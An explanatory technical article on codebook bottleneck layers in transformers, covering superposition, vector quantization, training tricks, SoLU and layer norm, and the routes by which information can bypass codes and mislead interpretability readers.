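# Discrete codebook bottlenecks in transformers and the information that can bypass them

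## Transformers, bottlenecks and the ways around them

Researchers add codebook layers to a neural network to make its inner workings easier to read. A layer normally passes on its activation, a long vector of numbers computed for each piece of input. A codebook layer replaces that vector with the sum of a few vectors, called codes, from a finite list learned during training. Each code is either active, at a fixed size, or absent. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) put codebook layers into transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and the models still predicted text with only a modest loss of accuracy. A person can look up which codes are active, work out what each one stands for, and swap one for another to change what the model does.

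Reading or editing the codes is much less useful if the same information can reach the model's output by another route. Someone who reads the codes would then see only part of what the model uses and might mistake it for all of it. An edit to the codes could also fail, because the original information would still reach the output. Whether such routes exist depends first of all on how the transformer's components are connected.

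### The residual stream and its sublayers

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The rest of the network then adds to the vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token.

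Two kinds of sublayer add to the stream. An attention sublayer moves information between positions. It contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a weight for each earlier position, transforms the vectors at those positions, and adds their weighted sum to the stream at the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer acts on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons.

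A transformer block contains one sublayer of each kind and updates the stream like this:

x_next = x + attention(x) + MLP(x + attention(x))

Here x is the residual stream as it enters the block, and attention(x) is the combined output of the attention heads. The last term is the output of the MLP, which takes as input the stream after attention's output has been added. Some transformers run the two sublayers in parallel, so the last term becomes MLP(x). Tamkin and colleagues used this parallel design for the models they trained on an artificial number task. Both formulas omit a normalisation step that rescales the input to each sublayer.

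The bare x is the important term for codebooks because a sublayer adds to the stream instead of replacing it. Elhage and colleagues point out that information persists in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it, and they saw hints that some neurons and heads do this by writing the negative of what they take in. Together, the bare x terms of all the blocks form a direct path from embedding to unembedding that passes through no sublayer. Nothing on this path moves information between positions, so by itself it can only reflect which token tends to follow the current one, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". But the stream also carries the output of every sublayer to every later sublayer, including ones twenty blocks further up.

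The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. A single MLP sublayer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a fifty-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one.

### Why activations are hard to read

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this word names a month". Individual neurons often don't correspond to single features, which makes a network harder to interpret. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. They call such neurons polysemantic.

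A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting features share them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. One network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored additional features as overlapping directions.

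Overlapping features interfere with each other. For example, five features can be represented by evenly spaced directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along either neighbouring direction gives about 0.31 instead of 0, and a reading along either far direction gives about −0.81. A nonlinear function that turns negative numbers into zero removes the far readings, and subtracting a small constant first removes the near ones too. But if two features that are not neighbours are active together, each reads about 0.19, while the inactive feature between them reads about 0.62. The scheme therefore works only if features are seldom active together, and it is hard to tell from the two raw coordinates which features are present.

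Feature strengths are also continuous, which makes them hard to interpret even when the direction is known. Tamkin and colleagues give the example of a feature at strength 0.52, which could mean that the feature is weakly present or that the network has only weak evidence for it. They also point out that there is no obvious threshold below which a feature counts as absent.

In the autumn of 2026, researchers began to dispute how bad the problem is in large models. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the classic examples of superposition. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, but calls this a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on the threshold for "one job". Tigges, Kowal and colleagues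 (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, add measurements from a related model, though they too find some genuinely polysemantic neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in their study responds to two unrelated inputs, the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but adds the name "John" for both. In their sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of cases.

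Neurons also do better than expected against the main alternative unit of analysis, the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to split activations into a larger set of mostly inactive parts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as these features.

These results weaken the case that a model needs rebuilding before anyone can interpret it, but they do less to reduce the number of parts to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the rise in prediction error to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the models grew, but the count rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. Even if each neuron had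 a clear meaning, nobody could read that many for every token.

### What a finite list promises

An information bottleneck is a point in a network that limits how much information can pass through. Information is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. An activation of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each can hold up to 16,384 bits. Choosing one code from a list of 10,000 takes only 14 bits, because 13 bits can distinguish only 8,192 possibilities and 14 can distinguish 16,384. Tamkin and colleagues describe their codebooks as bottlenecks in this sense.

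A short list of codes that are each either on or off is easy for a person to read, because there are no intermediate values such as 0.52 to interpret. One can collect every passage in which a code was active and look for what the passages share. If the code is active around "candle", "matches" and "lighter", a reasonable guess is that it relates to fire. A simple test is to switch the code on and see whether the model starts writing about fires.

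But a tight limit does not by itself produce readable codes, because training rewards the model for predicting text, which doesn't require the codes to match concepts that people have words for. In their artificial number task, where they knew the features in advance, Tamkin and colleagues found many codes with clear meanings and some with no pattern they could identify. The limit also applies only where the codebook sits, so a model with a 14-bit bottleneck on one sublayer can still move thousands of bits past it.

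### Around the codes, beside them, or inside them

Suppose a model with a codebook on one of its MLP sublayers is reading a French news story about a fire, and the active code is labeled "fire". The language of the text matters for the next word, but the label doesn't include it. The information that the text is French could still reach the output in three ways.

Information about the language could bypass the codes. The embedding of the current token, "incendie", entered the residual stream at the bottom of the network, and no layer has deleted it. The codebook restricts only what its own sublayer adds, so later layers can read the language directly from the stream.

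Information about the language could also bypass the codes in a remainder, the part of the activation that the readable version misses. Suppose the activation is (3.0, 1.2) for the French story and (3.0, 0.8) for an English one, and the "fire" code is (3.0, 1.0). The same code is active both times, but the remainder is (0, 0.2) in French and (0, −0.2) in English. Deleting the remainder removes this difference at this point, while passing it on gives later layers the language along with the code. Similarly, models without codebooks can carry features in activations so small that a reader would ignore them, as Elhage and colleagues suspected of their own softmax linear units.

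The information could also pass through the codebook but go unnoticed because the codes' labels are too coarse. For example, one code might activate in French stories about fires and another in English ones. Someone labeling the codes by topic would call both "fire" and miss that the choice between them encodes the language.

These problems need different remedies. Adding codebooks can block a path around the codes but doesn't fix a bad label, and improving the label doesn't address a remainder that no one inspects.

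### Measuring information and testing whether it matters

Mutual information puts a number on how much one thing reveals about another. It is the average number of bits by which learning the first reduces uncertainty about the second. Take a collection of texts, half French and half English:

- If a code is active on every French text and on no English one, seeing it settles the language, and the mutual information is 1 bit.
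- If the code is active equally often in both languages, seeing it changes nothing, and the mutual information is 0 bits.

A code that matches the language nine times in ten, with errors equally common in both directions, falls in between, at about 0.53 bits. The information a code carries about language is different from capacity, which is the most that a set of codes could transmit. A codebook with a capacity of 14 bits may carry no information about language.

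Researchers often look for information with a probe, a separate classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal representations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). If a probe can tell French from English using only the remainder, the remainder contains information about the language, but the model may not use it. If a probe fails, the information may be absent or the classifier may be too weak to extract it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), draws both distinctions.

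An intervention tests whether a model uses an internal variable: the researcher changes the variable during a run and observes how the output changes. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gave language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact they asserted. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they replaced a single neuron's activation with its value on the other statement in the pair. The model's margin between the right and wrong verdict, summed over both statements, fell by 52.7 percent, so the neuron causally affects the verdict. The result does not show that the neuron carries nothing else, or identify what supports the rest of the margin. If the output had stayed the same, the neuron might still have carried the verdict, with a second copy elsewhere compensating for the change.

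An ablation removes a component or signal, usually by setting it to zero or to its average, to see what depended on it. A small drop in performance doesn't reliably show that a component is unimportant, because other components can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another increased its effect and partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual attention heads, though the compensation was imperfect and noisy.

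Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than repair. Some components act as counterweights, constantly opposing others in proportion to how active those others are. If a component adds 5 points to the right answer and a counterweight takes 2 away, removing the component loses the 5 points but restores the 2, so the ablation shows a drop of only 3. They varied the strength of the signal in steps and tracked 81 later units in the four models. In 68 the contribution changed steadily with the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. They had picked the units for their links to words of truth and falsity, so the proportions may well differ elsewhere, but in any ablation a small drop can understate a component's contribution.

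Researchers can also remove a path before training and measure how well the model learns, which answers the separate question of whether the model needs that path. A model that performs well may have learned a substitute that the original model never used.

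## How a codebook layer replaces an activation with a few codes

Codebook layers adapt vector quantization, a classical data compression method that replaces each vector with the closest entry in a finite list, so that a sender needs to transmit only the entry's number. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the VQ-VAE (vector-quantized variational autoencoder), a network that learns its list of codes during training. The codebook transformer builds directly on the VQ-VAE.

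### The VQ-VAE

A VQ-VAE learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors, the quantization step replaces each vector with the nearest code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the codes. For photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, van den Oord and colleagues used a grid of 32 by 32 positions and a list of 512 codes. Each position takes 9 bits, so the whole image takes about 1/43 as many bits as the original. The rebuilt photographs looked only slightly blurrier than the originals.

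"Neural Discrete Representation Learning" describes a VQ-VAE trained on recordings of 109 speakers, with the speaker's identity given to the decoder as a separate input. The rebuilt recordings kept the words but changed the intonation, and switching the identity produced the same words in another voice. The decoder received only the codes and the speaker's identity, so any other information about the recording had to pass through the codes. Inside a transformer, information can bypass a codebook because the residual stream gives later layers other inputs.

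Van den Oord and colleagues also tried a quantization step that starts out continuous and gradually hardens into a choice of one code. They couldn't train a network from scratch this way because the decoder always learned to invert the step and recover the encoder's continuous output, so nothing was quantized. This is early evidence that a network in training will use a continuous channel if the design leaves one open.

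### From an activation to k codes

Tamkin and colleagues put a quantization step inside a transformer and let it choose several codes at once. They placed it on the output of each attention head, on the output of each MLP sublayer, or on both, in every case before the result joins the residual stream. For each token, the layer does the following:

1. It applies layer norm to the activation, which shifts and rescales the numbers to a standard mean and spread. Tamkin and colleagues found that this improved accuracy and stability.
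2. It computes the cosine similarity between the normalised activation a and each of the C codes: sim(a, c) = (a · c) / (|a| |c|). The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
3. It selects the k codes with the highest similarity.
4. It adds these k codes together, each with a weight of 1, and outputs the sum in place of the activation.

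C was 10,000 by default, and k was usually less than 1 percent of C.

Here is an example with an activation of (3, 4) and four codes. It omits layer norm, which would turn any two different numbers into (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

| Code | Vector | Cosine similarity to (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | 0.99 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 0.95 |
| 3 | (3, −1) | 0.32 |
| 4 | (−2, 2) | 0.14 |

With k = 1, the layer selects code 1 and outputs (2, 2), leaving a remainder of (1, 2). With k = 2, it selects codes 1 and 2 and outputs (3, 5), leaving a smaller remainder of (0, −1).

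The layer passes on (3, 5) and deletes the remainder. Later layers can't recover the remainder from (3, 5), because many other activations produce the same output. For example, (2.5, 4.4) is most similar to code 2, then code 1, so with k = 2 it also becomes (3, 5). With k = 1 it would become (1, 3), and later layers could distinguish it from (3, 4). The activation (6, 8) points in the same direction as (3, 4) and gets the same codes for any k, so the output doesn't reflect its greater length. The layer doesn't remove any copies of the deleted information that are elsewhere in the residual stream.

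The layer compares every code with the whole activation, not with what the first code missed, so it can choose several codes that resemble the largest part of the activation and leave out a code for a smaller part. Each codebook is fitted to one value of k because the layer adds every active code at full size. Codes that work well with k = 1 would add up to a vector that is too long with k = 2.

Comparing each activation with 10,000 codes takes a lot of computation. Tamkin and colleagues' largest model has 410 million parameters and activations of 1,024 numbers, so an MLP codebook needs about 10 million multiplications per token, more than the roughly 8 million in the MLP itself. They found that adding codebooks reduced speed from 14.8 to 4.6 tokens per second, or to 7.2 with a faster search method. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which proposes a different way to make transformers sparser,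 criticises codebooks for this slowdown and for how much they change the standard architecture.

### Training through a hard choice

Tamkin and colleagues start from a trained language model, insert the codebooks, and finetune everything together. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, has two parts:

L = L_LM + λ · MSE(C(a), stopgrad(a)), with λ = 1

L_LM is the usual language-modelling loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. The second part is a reconstruction loss, the mean squared difference between the codebook's output C(a) and its input a. Cosine similarity ignores length, so without this term the codes often grew and made training unstable.

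The stop-gradient, written stopgrad, treats the activation as a constant, so this term moves the codes toward the activation without moving the activation. In the example with k = 2, the output is (3, 5), the activation is (3, 4), and the reconstruction loss is 0.5. A training step of size 0.1 on this term lowers the second number of each of the two active codes by 0.1, so the output becomes (3, 4.8) and the reconstruction loss falls to 0.32.

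A VQ-VAE adds a commitment loss, which moves the encoder's outputs toward the codes. Tamkin and colleagues left it out because they found that blocking this gradient was important for preserving the network's abilities. The codes in a VQ-VAE only follow the encoder's outputs and receive no gradient from the error in the rebuilt image. In a codebook transformer, the active codes also receive gradients from the language-modelling loss, so a code can move away from the activations it replaces if that improves prediction.

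Choosing codes also creates a problem for training. Networks learn from gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a small change in each number. If the activation changes from (3, 4) to (3.01, 4), the layer still selects codes 1 and 2 and still outputs (3, 5). The exact gradient for the activation is therefore zero, so earlier layers would get no training signal through the codebook.

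The straight-through estimator solves this by copying the gradient at the layer's output and using it as the gradient for the layer's input, as if the two moved together. A common way to program it is:

output = a + stopgrad(C(a) − a)

The formula includes the continuous activation a, but its two copies cancel in the forward pass, as in (3, 4) + (0, 1) = (3, 5). Later layers therefore receive only the sum of the codes, apart from rounding error. Including a in the formula affects only the backward pass during training, where the second term counts as a constant and the gradient goes directly to a. Gradients also reach the active codes, but not the others.

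The copied gradient is an approximation. Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024), in *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick*, point out that all activations assigned to the same code get the same gradient, whether they lie close to the code or are about to switch to another. Their method instead rotates and rescales the gradient according to where the activation lies relative to its code. In one image model, this raised the share of codes in use from 2 to 27 percent and cut the quantization error by two orders of magnitude. The method doesn't change the forward output for a given set of weights, so it gives information no new way to bypass the codes.

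### Grouped codebooks

A single codebook worked less well on MLP sublayers than on attention heads, and raising k brought diminishing returns. Tamkin and colleagues therefore split each MLP output into equal chunks and gave each chunk its own codebook. In the 410-million-parameter model, they used 16 chunks of 64 numbers, and each chunk had a codebook with k = 64. Next-token accuracy on Wikipedia text was 48.46 percent with this setup, 42.47 percent with one codebook at k = 100, and 50.52 percent for a finetuned model with no codebooks.

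Grouping helps because codes from one chunk can combine with any codes from the others. Two codebooks of four codes each, with k = 1, store only eight codes but can produce 16 different outputs. However, grouping also gives a reader many more active codes to interpret. With 16 chunks and 64 active codes in each, every MLP sublayer has 1,024 active codes per token, as many as there are numbers in the activation they replace. A concept spread across the whole activation would also appear as separate codes in several codebooks, and a reader would have to notice that they belong together.

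### Codes that are never active

Many codes in a trained codebook are never used. Tamkin and colleagues measured this in a small model trained on their artificial number task, which has 100 states, each followed at random by one of 10 permitted successors. The model received each state as a two-digit number, one digit per token. It had 20 codebooks of 10,000 codes each, with k = 1. On an evaluation set of 1.3 million tokens, about 13,900 of the 200,000 codes (7 percent) were active at least once.

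Only 11 codes were active in the first MLP codebook. The model runs attention and MLP in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token's embedding and, with k = 1, can't use more codes than there are different tokens. The task has ten digits, and the eleventh code presumably belongs to a special token such as a start marker. Later codebooks, whose inputs can also depend on earlier tokens, used more codes, up to 3,071 for one attention head in the third block.

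Tamkin and colleagues found that starting with fewer codes was less accurate than starting with too many, so the spare codes seem to help during training. They also make the codebook harder to interpret, because a code that was inactive throughout the evaluation could still become active on unusual input, and nobody would have labeled it.

Two 2026 papers from the same group explain why codes fall out of use in image models. One of them, *Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun et al., 2026), traces the problem to updating only the chosen codes. When one image updates the encoder, the encoder's outputs for all other images shift too, but the codes for those images stay where they were. If an output shifts far enough, a different code becomes the nearest, and the old code may never be updated again. Larger batches should reduce the problem because they update more codes at each step, and they did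 so in the paper's experiments.

*NSVQ* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that the problem can reinforce itself. As codes drop out, the remaining ones fit the encoder's outputs less well. This makes the straight-through gradient less accurate, which causes the encoder to drift further.

When researchers finetune a codebook transformer, the activations move and only the active codes follow, so both conditions for this drift hold. Consistent with this explanation, Tamkin and colleagues found that their grouped model trained more stably and gained 4 to 5 percent in accuracy when the codes learned ten times faster than the rest of the network, which would help the codes keep up with the activations. They also found no benefit from starting the codes at the centres of clusters of activations. This may be because finetuning soon moves the activations away from those clusters, though they didn't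 test this.

There are now several ways to keep codes in use:

- **Moving all codes together.** SimVQ, from *Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer* (2024), freezes a random codebook and multiplies it by a single learned matrix. Each update to the matrix moves every code, including those that the current batch didn't use.
- **Moving nearby codes.** The NSVQ method also pulls unchosen codes toward the encoder's outputs, with the strongest pull on those closest by. Later in training it freezes the encoder so that the codes have a fixed target.
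- **Resetting inactive codes.** *TRACE* (2026), which trains a quantizer on a language model's activations, replaces a code with a current activation if the code has been nearly unused for 100 updates.

The first two methods work very well by the usual measure, the share of codes used. In the *NSVQ* comparison, a standard image model used 1.4 percent of its 65,536 codes, while SimVQ and NSVQ both used all of them. In another model, shrinking the code vectors from 128 numbers to 8 also raised use from 1.4 to 100 percent. This may partly explain why grouped codebooks, which have shorter vectors, do well.

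But full use doesn't guarantee good codes. Among the methods that used every code, a standard measure of error in the rebuilt images ranged from 2.10 to 2.88 (lower is better). These experiments also used a single codebook with one code per position, which is an easier case than a language model with hundreds of codebooks, each feeding into the next. If the methods also work there, people will have more codes to label.

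### Why the whole network has to change

Tamkin and colleagues tested which parts of their training recipe matter, using three models with codebooks only on the attention heads. One has a single layer and writes simple children's stories, another has four layers and learns the number task, and the third is the 24-layer, 410-million-parameter model, finetuned on Wikipedia articles. For the two text models, the table gives the percentage of next tokens predicted correctly. For the number task, it gives the percentage of generated steps that the rules permit. Random guesses among the 100 states would score about 10 percent.

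| Training method | Children's stories | Number task | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| No codebooks | 59.27 | 96.77 | 50.52 |
| Codebooks, whole network finetuned | 57.91 | 96.39 | 46.16 |
| Codebooks, network starts from random weights | 55.67 | 52.35 | 38.53 |
| Only the codes trained, on the language-modelling loss | 47.08 | 58.48 | 31.22 |
| Only the codes trained, on the reconstruction loss | 51.73 | 43.44 | 28.35 |

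In the last two rows, the original network runs on codes without adapting to them. On Wikipedia text, accuracy falls from 50.52 to 31.22 percent even when the codes are trained directly on prediction. Part of the reason may be that errors build up, since each layer receives input distorted by the codebooks below it and was not trained on such input. Finetuning the whole network recovers about 15 of the 19 lost points with the same number of codes and the same k. So a few codes represent the original activations poorly, but the network can learn new activations that they represent much better.

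Starting from random weights also lowers accuracy, but the reason is less clear. The Wikipedia model had previously trained on a much larger collection of text, so a random start also discards that knowledge. Without a randomly initialised model that has no codebooks for comparison, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the codebooks. The number task mostly avoids this problem because its starting model had no outside knowledge to lose. Accuracy on that task fell by 44 points, which suggests that learning a task first and adapting to codes afterwards is easier, although the pretrained model had also had more training overall.

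Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because Tamkin and colleagues did not tune each variant thoroughly. On the children's stories, for example, training the codes on reconstruction alone gave better predictions than training them on prediction itself, probably because the settings for prediction training were poor.

A gentler way of inserting the codes might reduce the remaining loss of accuracy. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) describes adding a codebook of 32,768 codes to a middle layer of a trained 24-layer audio network. The team found that inserting it all at once was unstable, so they phased it in:

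output = a + α · (C(a) − a)

α rose steadily from 0 to 1. Training at first updated only the codebook and the parts above it, and later the whole network. By the end, more than 99 percent of the codes were in use. The report doesn't compare the final quality with that from an abrupt start, so how much accuracy this schedule preserves is unknown.

The formula is equivalent to passing on the codes plus a share 1 − α of the remainder. In the earlier example with k = 2, setting α to 0.5 gives (3, 4.5), which is the codes' (3, 5) plus half of the remainder (0, −1). Using this method for interpretability requires α to reach exactly 1, because at 0.99 a hundredth of the remainder still gets through, and a later layer could amplify it.

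Because finetuning changes the whole network, people who read the codes are studying a new model, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. This is fine if a developer plans to deploy the codebook model, but it is a problem for someone auditing an existing model, because finetuning may have removed, added or moved the feature they are looking for. *TRACE* avoids this problem by freezing the language model and training only the quantizer, so its codes describe the original model. But that model was not trained to work from the codes, and the table's rows for frozen models suggest how much information in its activations a few codes may miss.

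Finetuning can also lead the network to route information around the codes. Neither loss penalises this, because the language-modelling loss falls whenever useful information reaches the output by any path, and the reconstruction loss only adjusts the codes. Some of the recovered accuracy could therefore come from information that moved into sublayers without codebooks, which in these experiments included every MLP. The ablations can't distinguish this from the network learning to express the same information in its codes, because both would raise accuracy.

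## Small activations as a hidden channel, and what hard selection closes

Codebooks are partly a response to an earlier attempt to make transformers readable. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic changed the nonlinear function in the MLP so that each feature would tend to get its own neuron. More neurons became readable, but some of the remaining information seems to have moved into activations too small to notice. Tamkin and colleagues cite this case as a reason to prefer codes that are either fully on or fully off.

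### How SoLU shrinks a feature and layer norm restores it

The new function, the softmax linear unit or SoLU, multiplies each number in the MLP's activation by its softmax:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. SoLU multiplies each activation by its share. For the activation (4, 1, 4, 1), the shares are about 0.476 for each 4 and 0.024 for each 1, so SoLU outputs about (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02). The 4s lose about half their size and the 1s lose nearly all of it. This discourages the network from spreading a feature thinly over many neurons.

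SoLU alone also made the models much worse at predicting text. They performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. After Elhage and colleagues added a layer norm directly after SoLU, models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models of 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

Layer norm subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Multiplying a vector v by a positive number α multiplies both its deviations from the mean and its standard deviation by α, so α cancels:

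LN(α · v) = LN(v)

The table follows two features through both steps. One has a neuron to itself, and the other is a pattern across four neurons.

| Stage | Feature on one neuron | Feature spread over four |
|---|---|---|
| Before SoLU | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| After SoLU | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) |
| After layer norm | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

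The researchers interpreted the activations in the middle row, where the spread-out feature's largest number is less than an eighth of the other feature's. But the rest of the network receives the bottom row, where the two vectors have the same length.

The identity also simplifies the formula. The denominator of the softmax divides the whole vector by one positive number, so layer norm cancels it:

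LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The denominator therefore changes the numbers people look at, but not what later layers receive. The exponential still matters, because it weakens small values relative to large ones in the same vector, and layer norm can't undo that. If both features in the table are present, the activation is (5, −1, 1, −1) and the final output is about (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58), so the spread-out pattern has almost vanished. Elhage and colleagues therefore suspected that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Features with their own neurons dominate whenever they are active, and the others have a large effect only when no feature with its own neuron is active.

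### What the SoLU experiments measured

To measure readability, several of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from its ordinary counterpart, at five model sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages in which it was strongly active. A neuron counted as readable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations.

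In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share that passed rose from about 35 to about 60 percent. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33 to 42 percent, or from about 20 neurons to 25, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggested that neurons in larger models may represent subtler concepts that take more than two minutes to recognise, but they didn't test this. A 16-layer model with the extra layer norm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two 16-layer models, so SoLU may not account for all of the improvement.

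The raters looked only at strong activations, so they couldn't have found information hidden in weak ones. To look for it, the team collected examples across the full range of activation strengths. One researcher took a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts, and sorted about a thousand examples from before and after the layer norm by whether they fitted that description. Among the weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the layer norm, as one would expect if it was enlarging features that SoLU had shrunk. But the test was informal and not blinded, and it covered only one neuron. The team acknowledged that the result might be biased but found the effect too striking to dismiss.

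They later lost confidence in the rating method as well. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning overall, but they wrote in a note added after publication that further experiments made them doubt this, especially for designs like SoLU that try to make strong activations look clean. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) examined the full range of activations instead.

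None of these tests shows directly that the network uses its weak activations. The best evidence is that accuracy recovered when layer norm made them larger. But the team had added layer norm to fix problems with scale and training, and some of the recovery may have come from those fixes. A more direct test would delete the weak activations and measure how much worse the predictions become.

### Newer evidence on weak activations

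Tigges and colleagues ran such a test in 2026 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model without SoLU. This type of model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 percent, so most weak activations in this model contribute little to predicting ordinary text.

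As inneratom-ai points out, the 7.8 percent figure excludes a shared expert that processes every token and that the test left unchanged. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons. The Gemma 3 models needed to keep an even larger share. Average loss can also hide information that matters a great deal on a few rare tokens.

In recent work, Cammarata finds that a neuron's weak activations mostly represent things related to its main feature. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If that is typical, a reader who ignores weak activations misses some nuance but not a second, unrelated feature. The "left/right" neuron suggested instead that weak activations can represent an unrelated feature.

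Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, which suggests another way to read the "left/right" result. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector, so a weak activation adds a shorter version of what a strong one adds, or of its opposite if the sign differs. The SoLU researcher sorted examples by their text, so the same contribution may have been useful in some that looked unrelated. However, studying neurons one at a time could miss a feature that exists only as a pattern across many of them.

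These findings weaken the original explanation of the SoLU results. Elhage and colleagues took the results as moderate evidence for superposition, reasoning that SoLU hurt performance by making superposition harder and that layer norm made it possible again. But SoLU shrinks any large group of neurons that are active together, even if each has a clear meaning. If 100 neurons are equally active, each keeps at most a hundredth of its value. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a narrow test of subject–verb agreement, but predicting ordinary text takes thousands per token. SoLU could therefore have hurt performance even without superposition, and layer norm could have helped simply by restoring the scale. This alternative doesn't explain the unrelated examples for the "left/right" neuron, but those examples are weak evidence.

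Researchers still disagree about superposition in neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the MLP, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the premise that neurons are polysemantic. Whichever view is right, someone reading activations could overlook information in small values, because layer norm can enlarge them whatever they represent.

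### Why layer norm can't restore what a codebook deletes

Tamkin and colleagues argue that a codebook closes this route because unchosen codes have a weight of exactly zero. Their claim follows from how the layer computes its output, so it doesn't need an experiment. SoLU leaves small differences between vectors, which layer norm can enlarge, but activations that select the same codes produce identical outputs, so layer norm has no difference to enlarge.

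The chosen codes also need a fixed size, because a variable strength can carry several features at once. Tamkin and colleagues give the example of a later layer that computes softmax(x, 2x − 1, 5x − 7) from a single strength x. The first output is largest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2. A code of fixed size is either present or absent, so the network has to express degrees by using different codes or several at once, and a reader can see which ones are active.

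The codebook layer's layer norm comes before the selection, so it can't restore anything the selection leaves out. It can affect which codes the layer chooses by subtracting the mean, but its rescaling doesn't affect the choice because cosine similarity ignores length.

Small differences in the activation can still change the output. Suppose k = 1 and the two best-matching codes are (2, 2) and (1, 3), as in the earlier worked example. Ignoring layer norm, the activation (3, 4.85) selects the first code and (3, 4.86) selects the second. The difference of 0.01 activates a different code at full size, so a reader can see the change.

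With hard selection, however, readers can no longer tell strong matches from weak ones. In the same example with k = 4, the layer would add the code with similarity 0.14 at full size, just like the code with similarity 0.99. The weak signal is now visible, but it may look more important than it is.

### Do sparse autoencoders close the same route?

Tamkin and colleagues contrast codebooks with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation as a weighted sum of feature directions. The autoencoders they had in mind use an L1 penalty, which charges for the total strength of all features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the full objective. For features with non-negative strengths zⱼ, it amounts to minimising the average of:

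‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ zⱼ

Here x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, and λ scales the penalty. Tamkin and colleagues object that this penalty doesn't force weak features to be exactly zero, so information could still pass through them.

An L1 penalty can switch features off completely, but it can also leave some on at strengths that a reader could easily overlook. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 and its best strength without the penalty would be s. With the penalty, the objective for its strength z is (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = s − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, a feature with s = 0.05 drops to exactly zero, while one with s = 0.12 stays on at 0.02.

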